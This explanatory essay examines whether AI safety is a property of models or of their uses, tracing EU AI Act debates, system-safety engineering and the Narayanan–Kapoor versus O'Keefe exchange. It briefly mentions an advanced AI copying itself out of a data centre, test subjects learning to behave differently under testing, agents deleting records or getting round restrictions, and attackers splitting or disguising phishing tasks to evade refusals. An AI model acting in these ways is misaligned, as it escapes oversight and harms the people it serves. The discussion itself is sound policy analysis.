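# AI safety as a property of use: how European rules regulate and test AI by what it is used for

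## What does it mean to say that AI safety depends on use?

AI safety is the field that works to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. The harm can be as ordinary as a hiring tool unfairly rejecting an applicant or as large as an attacker causing a blackout with a chatbot's help. A government that wants to regulate AI for safety must first decide what its rules apply to, and European lawmakers have mostly applied theirs to uses. The European Union's main AI safety law is the Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, which the EU published in July 2024 and amended in 2026. Part of it already applies and the rest will apply by August 2028, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, describes the law on its overview page, *AI Act*, as risk-based rules for "specific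 uses of AI".

Use-based regulation sets duties according to the purpose and setting in which people use a technology. The alternative, capability-based regulation, sets duties according to what the technology can do, or a proxy for its capability, such as the amount of computation used to train it.

A retail chain might license one language model, a program trained on large amounts of text (and, in this case, recorded speech) to produce fitting responses, and use it in four places. Office staff use it to draft letters. The website uses it to answer customers' questions. The personnel department uses it to read job applications and rank the applicants. The call centre uses it to infer from employees' voices whether they are angry, bored or upset. Can the model itself be called safe when the same trained program, with identical parameters, is used in all four places?

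### Model and system, provider and deployer

The four uses share an AI model, the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. They differ in the AI system, which is the model together with the interface, data, tools and settings that make it usable. The law relies a good deal on this distinction, but its definitions are incomplete. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the online text of the Act's definitions, has 68 entries, including "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model", but none for "AI model" alone. *Recital 97*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, partly fills this gap. It explains that a model is an essential component of a system but needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become one.

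Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, looked for a clearer distinction between models and systems in the academic literature and in more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found about twice as many definitions of systems as of models. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the specification of how to calculate with those numbers). Nearly everything else belongs to the system, including the system prompt (standing instructions that a company writes to steer the model) and any database from which the system fetches information while it runs. Filters that screen inputs or outputs are harder to classify, since some contain trained parameters of their own.

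In the retailer's hiring tool, the system includes the instruction to favour applicants with shop experience and the cut-off score below which nobody gets an interview. Changing either one changes how the tool treats people, even though the model stays the same. The European Commission reasons that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by using other software, is normally a system too, because it typically contains a general-purpose model and usually has some form of interface.

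Companies use the word "model" more loosely, often applying it to a product that bundles a model with filters and a system prompt. Sun and colleagues point to Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, which describes the product's safety filtering as well as the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have moved from "model cards" to "system cards" as their products came to include more parts. When a company says its model is safe, it may therefore mean the model with its filters on.

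The Act also distinguishes the roles of the people and organisations involved. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. Suppose a laboratory trained the retailer's language model and a software firm built the applicant-ranking tool on top of it. The laboratory is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the system, and the retailer is the deployer. If the retailer had built the tool itself for its own use, it would be both provider and deployer. Someone at home who asks the same model for help with a letter to their landlord is neither. The job applicants and call-centre staff, who have the most to lose if the tools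 go wrong, are also neither providers nor deployers.

The Act regulates AI by use, and it leaves it mainly to the provider to state what that use is. A system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider intends, as shown by the instructions, sales material and technical documents. A separate definition covers misuse that a provider could reasonably foresee.

### Hazard, harm and risk

In safety engineering, a hazard is something that could cause harm, and harm is the injury or loss itself. An open lift shaft is a hazard, but it does no harm until someone falls in, which is more likely in a school corridor than on a locked building site.

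The AI Act does not define hazard or harm. The closest it comes to listing harms is its definition of a "serious incident", which covers death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment. The definition also covers breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, such as the right not to be discriminated against, so the law can count a person as harmed even if they were never near a machine.

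The Act does define risk, in Article 3(2), as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. Engineers often multiply the two, so that a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing €10,000 counts the same as a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing €1,000. The Act does not specify how to combine them.

Some invented figures show how the formula applies to the retailer's model. Suppose the model misreads one document in a hundred. When it drafts letters, a clerk reads every draft and catches nine mistakes in ten, so one letter in a thousand goes out wrong, and the retailer usually has to apologise. When it ranks 2,000 applicants for 20 interviews, it misreads about 20 applications, and nobody rereads the ones at the bottom of the list. A qualified applicant placed there by mistake loses the chance of a job and never learns why. The hazard is the same in both uses, a model that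 sometimes misreads, but when the model ranks applicants, an error is ten times as likely to reach someone and does far more harm.

The formula is harder to apply to the fourth use. Even if a tool that infers employees' emotions were always right, the employees could still object that their employer has no business knowing what they feel. Better accuracy would not answer that objection, and it is hard to put a number on the severity of the harm. KASTEL's *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept*, a summary of research in Karlsruhe on the Act, identifies this as a puzzle in the law, because the word "risk" suggests a quantity while fundamental rights require qualitative judgement. In practice the formula is more a way to order the questions than a calculation that anyone completes. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels*, guidance from a German regulator, gives a simpler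 rule for practical use, that requirements get stricter as the risk of an application rises, and lists email spam filters and computer games as examples of low-risk applications.

### Two answers to "is this model safe?"

On one view, the question "Is this language model safe?" is incomplete unless we know what the model is used for. Estimating either half of the risk formula requires facts that can't be learned by inspecting the model: who is affected, what they stand to lose, whether a person checks the output and whether anyone can appeal. Similarly, whether a kitchen knife is safe depends on who is holding it. The retailer's model therefore raises at least four safety questions, one for each job, and the answers may differ.

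The other answer is that some abilities are dangerous whatever the model is used for. A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software, or talk a novice through growing a pathogen, still has that ability when it is drafting letters. Every system that developers build on the model has it too, unless something in the system blocks it. A provider can state an intended purpose, but a criminal can ignore it. The AI Act calls dangers of this sort "systemic risk", which it ties to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and to effects that can spread at scale along the supply chain. The European Commission likewise speaks of the models themselves when it says the Act aims to ensure that general-purpose models are "safe and trustworthy", and it notes how many systems are built on them.

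A Chinese criminal case bears on both answers. AlienChat was a subscription app that used another company's language model to hold conversations, and it produced sexually explicit text on a large scale. According to Sun and colleagues, the app's two developers argued that the capacity for such text was inherent in the model and that they had merely exposed it. The Shanghai court looked instead at how they had altered the system prompts, configured the safety constraints and designed the interaction. In September 2025 it convicted them of producing obscene materials for profit, and by January 2026 they had appealed. The ruling fits the first answer, since it located the fault in the product and in the people who shaped it. It hardly refutes the second, because the model could write such text before the developers changed anything, and the court did not have to decide whether the model's maker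 should have prevented that.

Few people hold either answer in its pure form. Someone who says that safety depends on use can accept that models have abilities, and someone worried about abilities can agree that hiring tools need rules about hiring. They disagree about how much of the danger depends on the setting. Nearly everything that matters in the case of the applicant-ranking tool lies outside the model, but much less does in the case of the pathogen.

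### The product-safety method

The AI Act takes its regulatory methods from the law on ordinary goods. In *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an introduction to the Act, the legal scholar Smuha calls it product-safety legislation at heart, which treats AI systems like products. The EU's approach to regulating products has stayed largely the same since 1985. Earlier laws spelled out the technical details, but from that year the law set only "essential requirements" and left the details to standards, as Deli-Vidács (2024) explains in *The Blue Guide*, a set of Commission slides. In 2008 the EU collected common provisions into the New Legislative Framework, which lawmakers use to write the rules for each kind of product.

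EU toy law sets an essential requirement that toys for children under three, such as rattles, must not have parts small enough to swallow or inhale. A technical standard defines the size limit with a test cylinder, and a loose part that fits inside it fails. European standards bodies write these standards, and a standard becomes harmonised once the EU cites it in its Official Journal. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities assume the toy meets the matching legal requirements unless someone shows otherwise.

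The next step is the conformity assessment, the check before sale. A toy maker that has applied the standards in full can usually do this itself, while a lift maker needs an outside body. The manufacturer then puts on the CE mark, its declaration that the product meets the EU rules, and the rattle goes on sale. After that, national inspectors, called market surveillance authorities, take goods from shops and warehouses, test them and can order a recall.

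The last stage is the weak one. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, reports that in 2025 authorities raised 4,671 alerts across the EU about dangerous non-food products, more than twice as many as in 2022. Toys accounted for 16% of them, second only to cosmetics. When inspectors examined toys and small electronic devices from four big online marketplaces that spring, laboratory tests found 84% of the products dangerous. The inspectors had looked where they expected to find dangerous products, so the figure does not describe toys in general, but checks before sale had not kept those products off the market. Authorities checked only 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, a level the Commission calls insufficient. *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (Euronews, 2026) reports that by September 2026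 the Commission was drafting a new law against non-compliant imports, with centralised enforcement.

Use already matters in this body of law. The rule about small parts depends on the age of the child the toy is for. Cooley's *The New Blue* (2022), a law firm's note on the Commission's guide to product rules, describes when an altered product counts as a new one, so that someone must take responsibility for it again. One condition is a change in its performance, purpose or type that the first risk assessment did not foresee. Another is a change in the nature of the hazard or a rise in the level of risk. The AI Act has a similar test, under which a change to a system is a substantial modification if, among other things, it was unplanned and alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

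The method suits software less well than it suits rattles. Ashton notes that the framework focuses on when a product first reaches the market. The Commission found this focus too narrow even for goods that people repair or recycle, and an AI system may change every few weeks. The standards are also late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published one harmonised standard for the AI Act, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

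A deeper difficulty is that the method assumes a product has a purpose. A rattle is for babies and a lift is for carrying people between floors, but the retailer's language model has whatever purpose the next developer gives it. The Commission's original proposal, in 2021, graded AI by risk. The Council and the Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, which can competently perform many distinct tasks and be built into many different systems. The European Parliamentary Research Service summarises the resulting AI Act as regulating AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

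## Why do some researchers and policymakers locate safety in the use and not in the model?

The idea that safety is a property of a whole system in its setting is older than modern AI. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told MIT News that aerospace engineers developed "system safety" in the 1950s for US intercontinental missiles. Leveson applied the approach to software in her textbooks, and engineers in Delft and York have since applied it to AI. Computer scientists who study misuse, lawyers who work on discrimination and developers who worry about the cost of regulation have reached similar views for different reasons. Their arguments vary in strength and do not all support the same rules.

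### Safety as a property of the whole system

Engineers who hold this view call safety an emergent property. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, defines an emergent property as one that is simple to describe for a whole system but needlessly complicated to describe in terms of its parts. A traffic jam is emergent in this sense, because taking a car apart would not reveal it.

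Some researchers and policymakers argue that accidents come from how parts, people and surroundings interact, and can happen even when no part has failed. An AI model is only one of those parts, so examining the model alone, however thoroughly, cannot show that it is safe.

Engineers reused guidance software that had worked safely on the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5, which flew a different path. On Ariane 5's first flight, in 1996, a value for horizontal speed grew larger than the software could handle, the guidance units shut down, and the rocket broke up within a minute of launch. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) describes a similar but milder failure in medicine, where a tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate when its developer validated it but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

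Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology brought the argument to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which draws seven lessons from Leveson's work. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) concentrates on the lesson that reliability is different from safety. Reliability is how consistently a model does its job, and engineers can measure it by testing the model alone. A face-recognition system may do its job perfectly and still help a malicious user single out a minority. Conversely, weather forecasts are often wrong, but flight crews cope because they get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, and that many safety-critical settings would do better with simpler models built for the job.

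That conclusion goes further than the argument supports. A brake disc cannot be safe in isolation either, but a crack in it is a good reason to stop the car. Dobbe wants engineers to work out what the whole system needs and then set requirements for each component, including the model. The argument shows that a good model is not enough to make a system safe, but it doesn't settle how much a bad model matters or whether the rest of the system can always make up for it.

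Another difficulty is deciding where the system ends. Dobbe includes users, work instructions and the surrounding organisation, and if the system is defined widely enough, every harm becomes a system harm. The claim is then true but does little to help a lawmaker decide whether the laboratory, the software firm or the retailer must act.

Korzekwa (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, points out in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* that product rules assume harm begins once people start to use the product, whereas an advanced AI could cause harm during development, for example by copying itself out of the data centre. A system-safety engineer can respond by treating the laboratory as the system and analysing its staff, network connections and model together. Use-based regulation does not cover this case, because nobody has yet given the model a use. The engineers'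 argument therefore supports something wider than rules about intended purposes.

Korzekwa also doubts that anyone can reliably test a finished AI. In one experiment, a researcher removed digital organisms that replicated too fast in a test environment, and the organisms evolved to recognise that environment and stop replicating there. The same problem affects any test before sale, whether it covers one use or all of them. Korzekwa thinks product-safety rules can be part of the answer, but not all of it.

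### Upstream and downstream safety

In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), three engineers at the University of York, compare traditional safety engineering with the way AI companies assess their most advanced models. They call assessment in the context of use "downstream" and assessment of a model's general capabilities "upstream". Their example of the downstream approach is a humanoid robot. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people most at risk are the maintenance staff, who must be able to switch off its autonomy before they approach it.

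A downstream engineer begins with a hazard, such as a syringe pump delivering the wrong dose, and works back to the faults that could cause it. The engineer then adds controls, such as backup parts of a different design, so that no single fault can cause the hazard. The work often results in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a specific job in a specific environment.

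Upstream, companies test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or automate a cyber-attack. They also hire experts to look for weaknesses (red teaming) and then adjust the model. Downstream engineers may aim for fewer than one dangerous failure in a million operations, but in the company tests that McDermid and colleagues discuss, attempts to get round a model's safeguards had success rates in the tens of per cent. The researchers add that whether such rates are unacceptable depends on the context of use, which the companies' safety frameworks mostly left out.

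Carmakers have tried to assess parts without knowing how they will be used, an approach called "safety element out of context". One of the three authors advised on such an assessment of an electric motor, which could drive each wheel separately, only the rear axle, or the rear axle and each front wheel. Covering all the possible arrangements was harder than analysing one real car, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

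McDermid and colleagues still see a role for upstream work, which could identify general ways in which models go wrong. Downstream engineers could then ask what each would mean in their own case. One example is distributional shift, when conditions differ from those in the training data. For a self-driving car, engineers would ask whether differences between French and German road signs could lead the car into danger.

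Some dangers also extend across settings. When an aircraft engine bursts, it can sever power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once, so aviation engineers analyse this separately as a "particular risk". The three authors suggest treating dangerous AI capabilities the same way. They also worry about failures with a common cause. Two models that learned from the same data will probably share limitations, so one may be a poor check on the other. Similarly, if a thousand employers rank applicants with one model, each could find its own use acceptable even though they all reject the same person for the same mistaken reason.

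Their proposal for regulators follows this division. Because it knows shipping, a maritime authority would oversee AI that plans ships' voyages. A national AI regulator would advise that authority. It would also deal with direct uses of general-purpose models, such as attempts to influence an election, and with failures that could hit several sectors at once.

### The missing context

The best-known statement of the view for language models concerns deliberate misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that whether an output does harm often depends on facts the model never receives, and that an attacker can withhold them. Without those facts, the model has no basis for telling good uses from bad ones, so most defences against misuse have to be outside the model.

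Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a malicious file or web page. A typical phishing email mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to click a link. Office workers send emails like that every day. The malicious part is the page behind the link, and the criminal does not need to show it to the model that writes the email.

Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests for such emails, and 50 come from criminals who word theirs just like everyone else's. If the model always complies, it helps all 50 criminals. If it always refuses, it turns away 9,950 honest users. If it refuses one request in five, it stops about 10 criminals and turns away about 1,990 honest users. As long as the requests look alike, any rule will on average refuse the same share of both groups, so the model can stop more criminals only by turning away more honest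 users.

Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in disinformation. Even a model that never wrote a falsehood could summarise a news story for a propagandist, who would then add misleading context. They cite research in which true but misleading posts contributed 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false ones. They also apply the argument to biological weapons, where most of a terrorist's questions would be about ordinary biology. They say a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to guarantee that it didn't help.

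The biological example shows that refusals cannot be a complete defence, but it does not show that they are a poor one. A model that refused only the few questions with hardly any innocent use would still give a terrorist some help, but it might make an attack slower to prepare and more likely to fail. Whether this justifies refusing some legitimate researchers depends on how many of them need answers to those questions and how bad a successful attack would be.

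Narayanan and Kapoor accept some exceptions. Sexual images of children are wrong to produce however they are used, so developers should train models to refuse such requests. Memorised copyrighted text is another exception. They first included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that a model has no information about who has consented. Many developers block all nude images anyway, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this is a reasonable trade-off, unlike blocking all emails. So even when a model lacks the context to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, a crude block can be good enough if honest users lose little by it.

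They also limit the claim mostly to misuse. They think it applies less strongly to bias, accidents and attacks that hide instructions in a model's input. When the concern is that people rely too much on a model's legal or medical advice, they agree that studying the model makes sense. They also don't regard red teaming or safety training as useless.

They recommend placing most defences against misuse where attackers use a model's outputs, as is already done with email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They also recommend that anyone assessing a model measure its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. By this measure, they judged that openly released models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws but a substantial risk of fake intimate images. That judgement was about the models of early 2024,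 and under this method it must be made again as capabilities grow.

The other two recommendations are about red teaming. One is that testers should find out what attackers will soon be able to do, so that defenders have time to prepare, instead of asking whether a model can be misused, since any model can be. The other is that outside organisations should lead this work, because a company that builds a powerful hacking tool to test its own model may find a danger that it cannot fix and would have to admit to. Outsiders have interests too, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that a few funders from the effective altruism movement had paid for much of the research on AI and biological weapons.

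### Rights and recourse

Equality law gives a separate reason to look at uses. Under EU law, a requirement that seems neutral can be discriminatory if it puts people of a particular ethnic origin at a disadvantage, unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Suppose the retailer's model scores how fluently applicants write, and applicants from one ethnic minority score lower on average. The retailer could probably justify using the score to choose people who will write to customers, but would have a hard time justifying its use to choose people who will stack shelves.

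Some researchers and policymakers argue that a person's rights are violated by how a decision treats them or by the lack of any remedy against it. Both depend on facts outside the model. In hiring, for example, they depend on what the job is and whether a rejected applicant can challenge the result. On this view, nobody can certify that a model will respect people's rights in every use.

This seems right but incomplete, because the cause of the discrimination may still be in the model. If a model gives lower scores to applicants with foreign-sounding names, every hiring tool built on it starts with that defect. A shop with 20 applicants has too few to notice the pattern, but the model's developer could test thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the name.

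Someone can agree that rights depend on use without accepting the EU's risk tiers, or product law in general, as the right way to protect them. Dobbe reports a widely shared concern that the AI Act's risk-based approach weakens its protection of human rights, citing two critics, Leufer and Hidvegi. If everyone has a right to equal treatment, violating that right is just as wrong in a use that the law ranks as low-risk. Dobbe also points to findings by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that the technology industry dominates the bodies writing the AI standards, including standards on preventing violations of fundamental rights.

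### Proportionality and O'Keefe's reply

Most uses of a language model, such as drafting a letter, carry little risk. A duty on the model applies to all of them, so most of the effort would go into uses that don't need it. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, made this case in a passage posted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (Willison 2024). Howard compares the creator of a model to the developer of a web browser or a calculator, who cannot prevent every harmful use. If such creators were liable for misuse, he argues, only big companies with well-funded legal teams could afford to make general-purpose tools. He would instead regulate risky applications in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

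How far this holds depends partly on cost. In an invented example, developers build 5,000 systems on one model. A safeguard in the model costs €2 million, and an equally good safeguard in one system costs €10,000. If only 20 of the systems have risky uses, protecting just those costs €200,000. If 1,000 do, it costs €10 million, and the safeguard in the model is much cheaper. The two costs are equal at 200 risky systems. This calculation leaves out how bad the harms are and the fact that criminals will not fit safeguards to the systems they build for themselves.

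Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a drawback of putting safeguards on uses. Because any video might now be fake, everyone has to change how they judge what they watch, and the developers of the video models do not bear that burden. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention the legal principle of the "least cost avoider", under which a duty should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, and this will sometimes be the model's developer.

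The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe answered them in May 2024 with "AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property", published in *Jural Networks*, a newsletter on AI and law. He thought many of their points were important and some were wrong. In his view, some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, and finding the best place takes skill and care. He thought a blanket statement that rules out one of these places does not help.

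O'Keefe asks a slightly different question from Narayanan and Kapoor. They ask where to find the facts that make a use harmful, while he asks where someone can usefully intervene. The answers can differ. For example, whether a gas leak kills anyone depends on the room, its ventilation and who is asleep there, but gas companies add a smell to the gas itself because that is far easier than fitting every room with a detector.

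A later paper by other researchers, *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026), supports O'Keefe on this point. It describes three places to limit what an AI can do: the training data, the model's learned parameters, and the controls on a finished system's inputs, outputs and actions. Each has its own weaknesses when used alone, so the paper recommends combining them. It also lists as an open problem that the same knowledge can serve good and bad ends, as with the phishing email.

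### Agents that have the context

Narayanan and Kapoor's examples mostly involve a person who asks a model for text and then uses it elsewhere. An AI agent may carry out the whole task itself. An agent running a phishing campaign has to pick the victims, write the emails, attach the malicious file and collect the stolen passwords. The argument's main premise then fails, because the agent has the facts that the email-writing model lacked, and a developer could train it to refuse.

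An attacker can respond by dividing the work, so that one agent writes the emails and another, in a separate session, builds the web page. The attacker can also lie and tell the agent that the campaign is an exercise to train a company's staff. Companies do run such exercises, so refusing these requests would again cause false alarms. If the developer has released the model's parameters, the attacker may also be able to retrain it to stop refusing. The argument therefore mostly holds for skilled and patient attackers, but it is weaker for the many people who lack the skill to divide up an attack and want an agent because it does everything for them.

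The company that runs the agent can also look for patterns across an account's requests. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this much easier than judging each request as it arrives, because investigators have more information and can take their time. This system-level safeguard works only while the attacker is using the company's service.

The argument for locating safety in the use applies least well to an agent that does harm without a criminal behind it. If an agent has all the relevant facts and still deletes a customer's records or gets round a restriction, missing context does not explain the behaviour. Engineers can limit the agent's access, which is a measure in the system rather than the model. But if the same behaviour turns up in accounting, programming and customer service, the model is the obvious place to look for the cause.

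### Who holds the view, and what they want from it

Several of these groups have something to gain from this view. Safety engineers' methods would become central to AI, and McDermid and colleagues call for a research programme to adapt them. Rights lawyers want duties that an affected person can enforce against the organisation that made the decision. Governments may want to protect domestic developers, and this may have been a motive for the 2023 paper in which France, Germany and Italy argued for regulating applications. A company that sells models benefits if the duties fall on the customers who build systems with those models.

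None of this makes the arguments wrong, and people who share the premise want very different policies. Howard would leave model developers largely alone. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have a moral duty to bear some of the costs of misuse, since they profit from the good uses, but that the law cannot make them do so. Dobbe is openly hostile to the large AI companies. AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), an opinion piece that sets out his position, opposes certificates for the most advanced models, arguing that they would help companies keep their products secret. It compares the certificates to those of the Peanut Corporation of America, whose chief executive had staff retest contaminated peanuts until they tested negative.

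Narayanan and Kapoor have since set out a broader position with Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which announced a non-profit research organisation, STABL, in November 2026. They sort views of AI by whether people take seriously its power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks, such as regulation and slow-moving organisations, that stand between a new capability and its effects. They say that many heads of AI companies see the power but neglect the bottlenecks, while other people treat existing institutions as fixed and want the technology to fit them. They take both the power and the bottlenecks seriously, and think too few other people do.

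They expect AI to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available, so they want many kinds of defence, including alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected. This largely keeps the 2024 essay's emphasis on defences outside the model. But they also plan to keep testing what models can do, above all whether agents can carry out open-ended AI research, as an early warning. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote.

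They criticise bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers, so their position is not a general argument for restricting risky uses either.

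## How did European governments come to regulate AI by its use?

Most of the AI systems that worried European officials in the late 2010s did one job each, such as scoring borrowers or recognising faces. The first official texts about them were a 2018 declaration, in which 25 European countries agreed to cooperate on AI, and non-binding ethics guidelines that the EU published in 2019 (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, 2026). Neither gave lawmakers a way to decide which systems needed binding rules and how strict the rules should be, but a panel of experts in Germany soon proposed one.

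### The German pyramid

The German government set up the Data Ethics Commission in July 2018 and gave it a year to recommend rules for data and algorithms. Its members came from science, politics and industry, and included privacy and consumer advocates. They presented 75 recommendations on 23 October 2019, according to *Report of the Data Ethics Commission strengthens Data Protection* (2019), a press release from Germany's data protection commissioner (BfDI), who sat on the panel.

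The Data Ethics Commission (2019) proposed ranking applications on a five-level pyramid by "criticality", meaning their potential for harm. Level 1 applications could do little or no harm and would need no special rules. At Level 2, operators would have to publish a risk assessment and tell people that they were using an algorithm. Level 3 applications might need a licence before anyone could use them. At Level 4, inspectors might also get a live connection to the system to watch it run. The state would ban Level 5 applications, wholly or in part.

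An assessor would place an application on the pyramid by estimating the likelihood and severity of harm. The AI Act later combined the same two quantities in its definition of risk. Severity depended on which rights were at stake, how many people the application affected and its effect on society as a whole. Likelihood depended partly on how much of the decision people left to the software. The panel distinguished software that informs a human decision, software that leaves the human little real choice, and software that acts alone. It thought the first two could be almost as influential as the third.

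The panel wanted assessors to consider the whole "sociotechnical system", including the people involved, and not only the program. It noted that the risk could depend on whether the operator was a state body or a company, and on how much market power the company had. Suppose a small bank and a dominant lender score borrowers with the same software. A borrower whom the small bank wrongly rejects can apply elsewhere, but a rejection by the dominant lender may leave no other option. The same program could therefore belong on a higher level when the dominant lender uses it.

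The panel regarded AI as one kind of algorithmic system, so its pyramid also covered much simpler software. It wanted the EU to pass a general regulation, with further laws for particular sectors. The authorities that already knew each sector would do most of the enforcement. Fortune (2019) pointed out that German privacy rules had fed into the EU's data protection law and thought the same was likely to happen with AI.

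That prediction was roughly right. The AI Act also bans the riskiest uses, puts almost no duties on the least risky ones, and requires providers to make clear when people are dealing with a machine. But EU lawmakers didn't adopt the live connections, and for most high-risk uses they let providers check their own systems instead of applying for a licence.

### The White Paper's double test

In February 2020 the European Commission published a White Paper on AI, setting out policy ideas for consultation before any law was drafted. Several member states were considering their own AI laws, and the Commission feared that companies would face different rules in each country. It also saw gaps in product safety rules, which did not clearly cover software sold on its own and, because they focused on the moment of sale, left out later updates. One of its examples was a children's smartwatch that does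 the child no direct harm but is so insecure that a stranger could use it to reach the child.

The White Paper proposed mandatory requirements on matters such as training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight, but only for high-risk applications. An application would normally count as high-risk only if both its sector and its particular use were likely to involve significant risks. The sectors could include healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector. A hospital's appointment system, for example, would probably be in a listed sector, but a fault in it would not normally be serious enough to justify new legislation.

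The Commission wanted the test to be easy to apply and to spare small companies unnecessary work. However, because an application had to meet both conditions, a dangerous use in an unlisted sector would not be covered. Retail was not among the sectors the Commission mentioned, so under the double test alone, the tool that ranks job applicants for the retailer in the earlier example might have faced no new requirements, even though the same tool might have faced some in a hospital.

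The Commission had seen this difficulty and proposed exceptions. AI for recruitment, or in situations affecting workers' rights, would always be high-risk, and so would remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features). The exceptions would have covered the retailer's ranking tool and probably its call-centre tool. But they weakened the case for any sector test, since hiring carries much the same risks for applicants in every sector.

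Others also found the definition unsatisfactory. In July 2020 the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, asked the Commission to revise it, as Agence Europe's *EESC recommends that definition of risk related to artificial intelligence be reviewed* reported. The think tank cep liked the idea of sparing low-risk applications but thought that companies could not plan unless the Commission explained when a risk was "significant".

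### The 2021 proposal

The Commission's April 2021 bill dropped the double test. Instead it listed specific uses in eight areas, including employment, education and policing, and classed any system intended for one of those uses as high-risk. AI used as a safety component in certain products, such as machinery, was also high-risk. The bill banned a few practices, required only disclosure that AI was involved for some systems, and imposed no new duties on the rest. Under the bill, the retailer's ranking tool was high-risk because it screened job applicants, and it no longer mattered what the retailer sold.

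The bill contained no rules for general-purpose models. According to Taylor Wessing, a law firm that followed the negotiations, the public was not yet widely aware of these models. The omission also resulted from the bill's classification of systems by intended purpose, because a general-purpose model has no intended purpose until someone chooses one.

The software firm that built the retailer's ranking tool was its provider, so it would have had to meet every requirement for a high-risk system, including those on training data. But the firm had never seen the data the laboratory had used to train the underlying model, and the bill did not oblige the laboratory to share it.

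The first calls to fill the gap came in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. They reached the Council, where ministers from the member states negotiate and a different country takes the chair every six months. According to Taylor Wessing, the Slovenian chair proposed an article confirming that general-purpose AI was outside the law until somebody put it to a use the law covered. The French chair reversed this in 2022 and proposed duties for general-purpose AI that might be used for high-risk purposes. The Czech chair then extended these duties to the full set of high-risk requirements.

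The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It left the Commission to decide later how the high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems. Providers that in good faith ruled out all high-risk uses in their instructions would also be exempt from those requirements.

### ChatGPT and the Parliament's answer

The argument about general-purpose AI had therefore begun before ChatGPT, but ChatGPT made it public and more consequential. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, and it now had to write rules for a product that millions of its voters were using for purposes as different as homework and legal advice.

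In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, published a policy brief with more than 50 signatories arguing that the law must cover general-purpose AI. The signatories said that these models carry risks of their own, for instance from their training data, and that every product built on a model can inherit those risks. They argued that rules covering only the applications would come too late to address decisions made in training. They also objected to the Council's exemption, warning that a large developer could use a standard disclaimer to pass all responsibility to customers who had neither the access nor the resources to fix the model.

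The objection about access is hard to answer. A small software firm can test whether its ranking tool treats applicants fairly, but it can't inspect the training data or retrain the model if the tool fails. It is less clear what the laboratory should have to do about uses it can't foresee. The signatories warned against relying on a few narrow tests, which could become a box-ticking exercise, but lawmakers still had to decide what would be enough.

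The Parliament adopted its position in June 2023. It introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that developers train on broad data and that others can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Providers of such models would have duties whatever the risk category of the eventual use, whereas the Council's text brought general-purpose systems under the rules because somebody might use them for something risky.

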